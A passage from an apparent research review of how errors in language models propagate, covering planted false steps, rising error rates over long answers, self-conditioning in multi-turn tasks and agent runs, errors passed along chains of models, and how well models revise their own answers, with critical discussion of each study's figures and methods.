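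For nearly all the questions, these controls are evidence against the idea that a false statement keeps a model from using what it knows. If the wrong name had kept GPT-OSS from using what it knew about Fujioka, the right name should have led to better details than Tanaka's name did. The models should also have given the right answer more often in isolation. Shorter answers don't explain the drop in errors, since the typical continuation was 28 or 29 words long in every version. Qwen, the one model that produced a reasoning trace before answering, may be an exception. It made later errors in 3 of 14 answers after the true fact and 7 of 14 after the false one, but the sample is too small to draw a conclusion.

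Sadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. Later details may have depended on the original error, so replacing it with anything else would prevent them. Or the model may have invented some of the later claims independently of that error, and just happened to do so less often after a new beginning.

They kept only answers in which the model had built on its mistake, so almost any new continuation would tend to look better by comparison. This makes the second explanation more plausible. A further control would be to sample a new continuation from the original wrong name. Without that control, the fall from 92.5% to 48.1% probably overstates how far the first errors had spread.

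Sadi and colleagues also asked the question in isolation only once, with one wording, so the result can't rule out recall failure. The question tested the first fact but not the later claims. They didn't ask GPT-OSS in a new session whether the engineer it had named worked for that employer, the kind of check Zhang and colleagues used.

### Why the choice of questions matters

The two studies are compatible because they used very different questions. Zhang and colleagues chose problems where the model could often check the supporting claims by dividing numbers, reading a list or recalling a senator's college. Sadi and colleagues chose obscure facts that the models could almost never state, so the first error seldom stopped a model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

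Sadi and colleagues accept that suppression may occur on questions like Zhang's, and suggest repeating their test on questions that each model answers correctly in isolation. Jia and Mu (2026) come close to doing this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly with written reasoning, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue.

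| Type of question | Accuracy before any change | Wrong final answer after one false step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

One false step can therefore make a model wrongly answer a question it had just got right, though it usually doesn't. Even among knowledge questions, the rate of such errors ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts. The rate was consistently lower in a model trained for reasoning. In school mathematics, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the false step.

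The experiment probably overstates the effect on the harder questions. Some of the original right answers there were presumably lucky, so the model might have gone wrong on a second attempt even without a planted error. Some of the planted steps also went further than a typical slip, by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. Because Jia and Mu wrote the errors themselves, the results may not apply to mistakes a model makes on its own.

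Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at errors that models make unprompted, on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They measured how much probability the right answer had at the moment the model chose its first token:

P_mass = Σ P(v | question), summed over every token v that could begin an accepted answer

In one illustration, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 24%, "St" 12% and "C" 13%, so the tokens that begin an accepted name total about 50%. But the most likely token is "Mos" at 31%, so greedy decoding picks it and the answer is wrong from that token on.

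Across nine instruction-tuned models, P_mass was at least 0.2 in 16–47% of the wrong answers, and the share was higher in larger models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge. The evidence for this is weak in most of these cases, because in roughly four out of five the model generated a token that could begin the right answer and then continued differently, for example with "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is not evidence that the model was close to producing "Smith".

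If we count only the cases where the first token was wrong, the share falls to between 3% and 10% of all errors. Some of those may also be coincidences, since a token such as "C" can begin many answers. In the clearer cases, the model did give some probability to the right answer but chose a wrong first token, and it may be able to recover from these errors without outside help. With a P_mass of 0.2 or more, sampling instead of greedy decoding would pick a token that fits the right answer at least one time in five.

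## How errors accumulate over long answers and long tasks

A long answer usually contains more errors than a short one, even if no error ever causes another. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the number of steps, H, after which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to s:

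H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693.

Errors that accumulate in this way are not evidence for the context account, which predicts that earlier errors will raise the error rate per claim or per step. Longer text or harder later steps could also raise the rate, so an experiment has to rule out these causes.

### Error rates at the start and end of an answer

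In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how unsupported claims become more likely over the course of an answer in 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, all with thinking turned off. The models wrote biographies, answered open-ended factual prompts from the LongFact++ set, and described subjects that users had asked chatbots about. A Claude model split each answer into claims and checked them against web pages. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve relating a claim's position in the answer to its chance of being unsupported.

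The table gives results for eight of the models. The error rates at the end are calculated from the published starting rates and relative rises.

| Model | Biographies: start | Relative rise | End | LongFact++: start | Relative rise | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
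| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44.1% | 62.9% | 72% | 31.9% | 39.7% | 45% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 28.3% | 24.5% | 35% | 13.7% | 136.7% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.4% | 35.1% | 94% | 50.9% | 25.7% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.4% | 174.2% | 29% | 25.5% | 79.5% | 46% |

The table doesn't support Chakrabarti's conclusion, drawn from the relative rises, that bigger models are less reliable. Qwen3-32B's error rate more than triples over the course of a biography, but it still ends at about 45%, half the final rate of Qwen3-4B. Its relative rise is large partly because it starts so low. Qwen3-4B starts at 66.5%, so its rate could rise by at most about half, even if every claim at the end were wrong.

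The slope of the fitted curve is a fairer comparison because it doesn't divide by the starting rate. A slope of 1 means the odds of an error multiply by about 2.7 between the start and end of an answer. For the four Qwen models in the table, from smallest to largest, the slopes are 1.78, 1.12, 1.09 and 1.65 on biographies and 1.00, 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14 on LongFact++. The slope was statistically significant in 20 of 22 cases on these two sets, so errors become more frequent as an answer goes on. But there is no clear sign that the effect grows with model size from 4 billion parameters upward.

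The subjects from real chatbot conversations give Chakrabarti's claim more support. On these, Qwen3-32B started clearly better than Qwen3-4B (45% against 59%) but ended slightly worse (about 85% against 82%). The pattern is not consistent, since Qwen3-14B ended at about 70%, and the test covered only 48 subjects.

### Whether later claims concern less familiar facts

People who write a biography often begin with the best-known facts. If models do the same, their later claims will be less accurate even if earlier errors don't affect them. Chakrabarti compared chatbot answers about subjects with and without a Wikipedia page, and the error rate rose within answers in both groups. The rise therefore isn't limited to obscure subjects, but the comparison can't show whether the later claims about each subject involve lesser-known facts.

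Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this more directly with GPT-4o. When they asked for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were right. At about 500 words, 90.5% were. They ran three experiments to find out why:

- **Earlier errors:** They put a mistake in the first sentence, such as a birth date for Harrison Ford that was a year and a day late, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% after the original one.
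- **Length:** They had the model write between 100 and 500 words about a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words about the person's career. The accuracy of the career section stayed at about 92.5%.
- **Running out of facts:** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher with two topics.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably and fills the rest of the answer with less reliable ones. The third experiment is good evidence for this. The first is weaker evidence that earlier errors don't cause later ones, because little in an actor's biography depends on the exact birth date. A false profession or university would be a harder test.

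If running out of facts explains most of the decline, it probably also explains part of the rise that Chakrabarti measured. Neither study checked how often the later facts appear in training data. Another useful test would be to ask the model in a new session about the facts it got wrong late in an answer.

### False claims in a row

Chakrabarti also looked at pairs of neighbouring claims, using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones.

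| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio of the two error rates grows with model size, but both rates fall, and the difference stays at about 20 percentage points in the three larger models. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong partly controls for how obscure the subject is. However, neighbouring claims are often about the same period of someone's life, so two errors in a row may just reflect a gap in the model's knowledge of that period.

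Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern in GPT-4o but call it weak, with a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and none at longer distances. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If a model gets 9% of its claims wrong, a correlation of 0.1 implies that its error rate is more than twice as high after a false claim as after a true one (roughly 18% versus 8%).

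### Disagreement with a stronger model

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For each token x that could come next, the disagreement between them is:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Here p_M is the probability that the model gives the token and p_O is the probability that the stronger model gives it. Averaging over the possible tokens, weighted by p_M, splits the squared disagreement into two parts:

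E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias, which depends on how much the two models disagree on average. The second is the variance, which depends on how much their disagreement varies from token to token.

Suppose the weaker model has to name the university of Edda Korvald, an invented chemist. It gives Oslo and Uppsala 50% each, while the stronger model gives them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, δ is 1.61 for Oslo and −0.59 for Uppsala, so the squared bias is 0.26 and the variance is 1.21. If the stronger model had also given each city 50%, both would be zero, but the weaker model's own probabilities would be the same, so it can't calculate the variance from them.

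Chakrabarti's further claim that the model can read no part of the variance is too strong, because one term in its expansion, Var[log p_M], depends only on the model's own probabilities. That term is zero in the Korvald example, so it wouldn't help there. A model's internal activity might still predict the variance, as probes can sometimes predict whether an answer is right. The stronger model can also be wrong, so disagreement with it isn't necessarily an error.

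At the start of the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty and the variance of its disagreement with a stronger model both rose sharply. The uncertainty fell halfway back to its usual level within one token, while the variance took three to five tokens to do the same. A model can therefore seem confident again while the stronger model still disagrees with it.

Chakrabarti then intervened while the models were writing. Whenever the stronger model clearly favoured a token that the weaker one underrated, the method changed the weaker model's probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average disagreement. Across six models, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Increasing the variance helped the Qwen and OLMo models little or not at all, which suggests that the benefit didn't come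 from simply disturbing the text.

These figures are an upper limit, as Chakrabarti acknowledges, because the best setting for each model was chosen after seeing the results. The Qwen and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. The method also brings in outside knowledge, because the stronger model's probabilities determine when to intervene and which tokens to make less likely. Keeping the average disagreement fixed stops the weaker model from copying the stronger one, but it doesn't remove this help, so the reduction isn't evidence that a model could prevent these errors alone.

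Another test measured semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. High semantic entropy signals a possible hallucination. When a model made several unsupported claims in a row, average semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims than for the first. Chakrabarti interprets this as a sign that the model's own signals fail to reveal errors once it has committed to a mistake.

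The lower scores could also be due to the obscurity of the details. The method compares each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and gives it a score of zero if none of them mentions the detail. The reported results also don't include scores for true claims, so we can't tell from them how many of the later errors a detector would miss.

### Errors planted in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which missing knowledge can't cause errors. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't count again on later turns.

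Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop in accuracy after an error-free history is due to the length of the task. If accuracy falls further as they add errors to a history of the same length, the errors are causing the additional drop, an effect called self-conditioning.

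Longer histories and earlier errors both made models less accurate. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But these models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

This is the clearest causal evidence that errors in the context can produce new errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model continues the pattern it sees, much as it learns from worked examples in a prompt. Simhi and colleagues' prompts with three wrong examples may have worked the same way. The effect may differ in size for factual writing, where one false claim doesn't turn the whole text into a list of wrong answers.

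Thinking removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models trained to think. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation of the text. Another is that these models worked on each turn afresh, since their thinking didn't refer to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned.

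Asking the models to check themselves was less successful. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better for Gemma 3 12B. This removed many of the old errors, so the model didn't have to find and overcome them. Dropping the earlier turns was possible only because the task needs nothing from them except the latest total. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when dividing long tasks into parts, since each part needs enough nearby context for the model to correct errors.

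A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B count records with thinking turned off, then secretly added 10 to one of the counts it had written. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When a message with the correct count came before every new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

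A single reminder was less reliable in a harder version of the task, where irrelevant text before each record disrupted the count. Of 15 runs that received one reminder after their first error, 8 returned to the right count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again. The experimenter supplied the reminders, so this was external correction.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching a website or running commands. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They judged the runs afterwards and didn't plant errors, so their estimates can't establish that self-conditioning caused the failures.

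*DeLoop* (2026) studies a failure that is easier to identify, in which an agent repeats an action and gets the same result. Training Qwen3-32B to prefer actions that broke the loop, using examples from its own runs, cut the loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9%. The share of tasks it completed rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Long runs also make mistakes harder to trace. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models reviewing agents' work were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

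### Conversations that reveal a task gradually

In an ordinary conversation, a model may answer before the user has supplied all the details. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into several messages. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

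Researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. On average, performance was 39% lower when the instructions arrived over several messages than when they came all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

The models could still do well in their best attempts. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and found that scores near the top of the range fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. They attribute much of this to models guessing missing details, proposing a solution too early and then relying on it too heavily.

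Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the details arrived gradually, 76.6% when a final message restated them all, and 90.9% when it received the same details without the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered the score even when the model had all the facts. This fits the context account, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's wrong answers from that of the extra text.

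The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their answers were 33% longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions, which then became part of the conversation. In the running-total task, by contrast, the model had all the information it needed at every turn and could ignore its earlier answers. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be larger or smaller in current models.

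### Chains of several models

When one model's output becomes another's input, the second model may never receive the evidence behind a claim. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four models to write financial reports. The first model extracted figures from company filings and was the only one with access to them. The second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the report, and the fourth reviewed it.

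Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the first model's output. In their illustration, that output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second model uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third attributes the increase to supply problems, and the fourth approves the report because it is consistent.

Without access to the filings, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the false figures in the first model's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Several other models were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, probably because a changed percentage more often looks implausible. The later models in the chain are missing knowledge. Unless they have memorized Boeing's accounts, they can judge whether a figure is plausible but not whether it is correct.

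Singh and Pawar then added automatic checks that compared the figures with reference values. Without any checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained at the end, compared with 58.4% with one check after the last model and 16.2% with a check after every model. This comparison favours early checks because the final check could report an error but not correct it. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all the checks together caught 76.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from comparing the figures with the reference values before another model had used them.

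## Asking a model to find and fix its own errors

When there is no reference to check an answer against, the simplest fix is to show the model its answer and ask it to check for mistakes. This kind of intrinsic self-correction keeps the first answer, including any errors, in the context.

A correction can involve three steps: detecting that something is wrong, locating it, and producing something better. The second step is needed for a long biography but not for a one-word answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the steps separately for three older models on school mathematics. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, so a model can evidently fix an error without flagging it, by solving the problem again. The detection figures are hard to interpret because the test included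 only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

Li also showed each model its own earlier answer about where the error was. This lowered the correction rate to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude. Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 out of 30 to 8.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

A second attempt can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so counting corrected errors isn't enough. The change in accuracy is:

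change = (wrong answers repaired − right answers spoiled) / all answers

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, also writes this in terms of rates. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if R is more than A / (1 − A) times as large as H. If a model is right half the time, R has to exceed H, but if it is right 95% of the time, R has to be more than 19 times H.

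Two of Zhang's results show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started with only 17% of its answers right. It made 19% of those wrong, but that was only 44 answers against 381 corrected, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. The 70B model started with 89% right, so although it made only 5% of those wrong, it lost 159 right answers and corrected 122, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

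The smaller model's starting score is very low for school mathematics. Zhang counts missing or unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the smaller model's gain may come from better formatting on the second attempt.

### The early negative result

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked four models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the models' accuracy on school mathematics and multiple-choice commonsense questions.

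| Model | Mathematics: first answer | Mathematics: after two rounds | Common sense: first answer | Common sense: after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every score fell when the models reviewed their answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the common-sense questions include plausible wrong options, and that asking a model to review its answer nudges it towards one of them. Their closest equivalent to a factual test was 100 closed-book questions that each combine several facts. GPT-4 fell from 49% to 43% on these and GPT-3.5 from 26% to 25%, but 100 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

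The formula explains the gains in earlier studies that used an answer key to stop the model at its first right answer. Stopping there sets H to zero, so even random guesses would raise the score. With the key, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains credited to revision had simpler causes. In one writing task, the request to revise described the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. On mathematics problems, a debate among several copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over the same number of separate answers scored 88.2%.

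These warnings about method still apply, but the finding that revision lowers accuracy no longer holds as a general rule. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang examined. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which tested five newer models, reports that revision improved accuracy on every test when results were pooled across models. Neither study tested simple factual recall.

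### A second attempt at trivia questions

For facts, the best evidence comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions briefly, without reasoning. They then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, with the answer and verdict still in context, they asked it for the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

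The model endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The published rates imply that about five in six of the answers it did reject were wrong.

The model gave 1,764 wrong answers. It rejected 540 of them and changed 528 of those. It endorsed the other 1,224 but still changed about 328. Roughly a third of the 856 changed answers became right, and the rate was between about 28% and 40% whether the model had endorsed the answer or rejected it.

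The reported gain and its significance test together imply about 310 repaired answers and 43 spoiled ones. R is then about 18% and H about 0.8%, and the formula gives:

0.245 × 0.18 − 0.755 × 0.008 ≈ 0.038

This matches the reported 3.7 points, apart from rounding. With 75.5% of first answers right, R had to be more than about three times H for revision to raise accuracy, and it was more than 20 times H. Revision helped mainly because the model rarely changed right answers to wrong ones.

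If the model had detected and changed every wrong answer, and repaired them at the same rate as the ones it did change, its accuracy would have risen only to about 84%. In the remaining errors, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another, as expected if it had never learned the fact or couldn't recall it.

Reviewing may also explain less of the gain than it seems to. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were often long and included some. Gekhman and colleagues found that extra text before an answer helps a model recall facts, so Gemma might have improved just as much if it had answered the original question at length. Kumaran and colleagues point out that they used greedy decoding, which rules out lucky resampling, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the longer format. The longer answers were also harder to grade. The grading model agreed with exact text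 matching on 93% of first answers but only 84% of second ones, a difference larger than the gain.

Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 58.5% to 63.2% in the same test. It detected half of its errors, compared with Gemma's 31%, but when it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct only 27% of the time.

### How a model can reject its own answer

A model can reject an answer it has just chosen, even though the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict. If the review used only the token probabilities that produced the answer under greedy decoding, the same answer would still look best.

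Kumaran and colleagues liken writing an answer to recall and judging one to recognition. When the model writes an answer, it has to find the fact starting from the question. When it reads a finished answer, it can check whether the whole answer fits the question. People can likewise fail to recall a name but know that a suggested one is wrong.

To test this, they measured how well different signals predicted the model's verdicts, using AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens scored 0.48 at predicting which ones the model would reject, while the confidence it had stated earlier scored 0.74. The verdict therefore uses information that the token probabilities don't contain.

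They go too far, however, in arguing that a system with only the first signal could not detect its errors, because a low probability is itself a sign of a possible error. Token probabilities predicted whether Gemma's first answer was right with a score of 0.76, slightly better than its stated confidence at 0.74. But under greedy decoding, the probabilities can't point to a better answer.

The most informative signal was at the line break right after the answer, where the model has processed the question and answer but not the request to check the answer. A probe trained on the model's activity at that token predicted the verdict on wrong answers with a score of 0.96. Most of the information behind the verdict is therefore present before the model processes the request.

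Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this signal. Replacing the answer's tokens with average values almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only the activity at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

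The signal is much worse at predicting which errors the model can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe scored 0.61, meaning that it would rank an error the model fixed above one it didn't 61% of the time. The probe did better than two measures taken from the model's output, stated confidence (0.52) and the strength of the verdict (0.53). But 0.61 is too low to conclude that the signal encodes whether the model knows enough to fix its answer. For Qwen, the probe scored 0.68.

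In another test, Gemma judged wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. It endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. The gap has a simpler explanation than favouritism towards its own answers. Gemma could answer most of the 1,929 questions correctly, but its own errors came only from those it got wrong. A fair comparison would test whether Gemma endorses the same error more often when it is presented as its own than when it is presented as GPT-4o's.

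### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran that comparison on 14 open models that don't think before answering. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the planted answer is 3. Tsui placed the error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model responded. The measure of the gap is:

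blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply / share corrected in user's message)

Tsui found that models corrected far fewer errors in their own replies than in the user's message, with an average relative drop of 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors corrected in each condition. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Type of error | In the model's own reply | In the user's message | In own reply, followed by "Wait" |
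|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The models clearly could correct most of these errors, and a single word was often enough to make them do it. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

Some of the "blind spot" failures may be cases where the model never began a review, so they don't establish that models can't see their own errors. A model has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own finished answer, its most likely next step is to stop. "Wait" may help simply because it makes the model continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose message contains the error from the effect of where the error falls in the conversation.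 Every test item contained an error, so the results don't measure how many correct answers "Wait" would make wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the models process the two positions differently internally. Tsui calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for user messages while the model processed its own error. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of school mathematics errors corrected rose from 2% to 26%. A random shift of the same size left it at 2%. "Wait" barely shifted the activity in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

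Tsui attributes the gap to training data. In five common collections of training examples for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Models trained to reason have little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning corrected 92% of school mathematics errors when they appeared in its own reply and 89% when they appeared in the user's message. Across the three sets of errors, Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of those in its own reply with thinking off, 84% with thinking on, and 87% with thinking off and "Wait" added.

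Presenting a model's error as the user's seems to have a much smaller effect for facts. Tsui took factual errors that two models had made and presented them as the user's. Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 5.3% of 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130. Results were similar for the models' own errors in mathematics, at 4% to 10%. Planted errors are easy to correct because they are usually about things the model knows, which is less often true of its real errors. Even these low figures may overstate the effect of presenting errors as the user's, since the models might have corrected some of them just by answering again.

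Tsui treats the low figures as a lower bound on the errors a model had the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors could come from missing knowledge, failed recall, or failure to recognise the error in either position. The blind spot is therefore good evidence that models don't use all their abilities, but it explains few of the factual errors in this small sample.

### Sticking to a visible answer

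An earlier study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model is more likely to keep an answer when the prompt shows that it gave that answer. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. After the model answered each question, they asked it for a final answer. In half the conditions its first answer was visible, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice from an invented second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank.

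The model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It changed a visible answer only after opposing advice, never when the advice was blank or agreed with the answer.

The model changed its answer more often when the answer was hidden, but that isn't necessarily better. It was answering again with random sampling, so some of the changes were noise. The rates also don't show whether the changes improved accuracy. The researchers had set the difficulty so that about three-quarters of first answers would be right, and at that level a model that sticks to its answers keeps more right ones than wrong ones. The results do show that when a model leaves a visible answer unchanged, this is poor evidence that it has checked the answer.

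Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite problem, which is that models give too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

It should therefore keep its answer, but with less confidence. Opposing advice lowered the tested models' confidence by more than the rule allows, and supporting advice had a smaller effect. A model asked to review its answer may just repeat it if the request sounds neutral, or give up a right answer if the request sounds like criticism.

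The wording of the request affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction to double-check lowered it the least, and the more forceful instructions to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

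### Which tasks benefit from revision

Revision works best when the model can check an answer without relying on memory. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* includes a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each of several variables to make a formula true. Checking a solution is easy even when finding one is hard. The table compares results on this puzzle with results on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Figures are percentages of all questions.

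| Model | Puzzle: repaired | Puzzle: spoiled | Exam: right at first | Exam: repaired | Exam: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 on the puzzle, 2.5 on the exam) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

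On the puzzle, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam, all five still improved their overall scores, though only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. But four of the five changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku got 11% of the questions right at first, then lost 8.5 of those 11 percentage points when it revised its answers.

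Gains on the exam are weak evidence that the models recognised their errors, because switching answers at random can also raise a very low score. A model that gets 10% of five-option questions right would reach 22.5% if it switched every answer to another option at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the least, but it also had the highest starting score, so random switching would have helped it the least.

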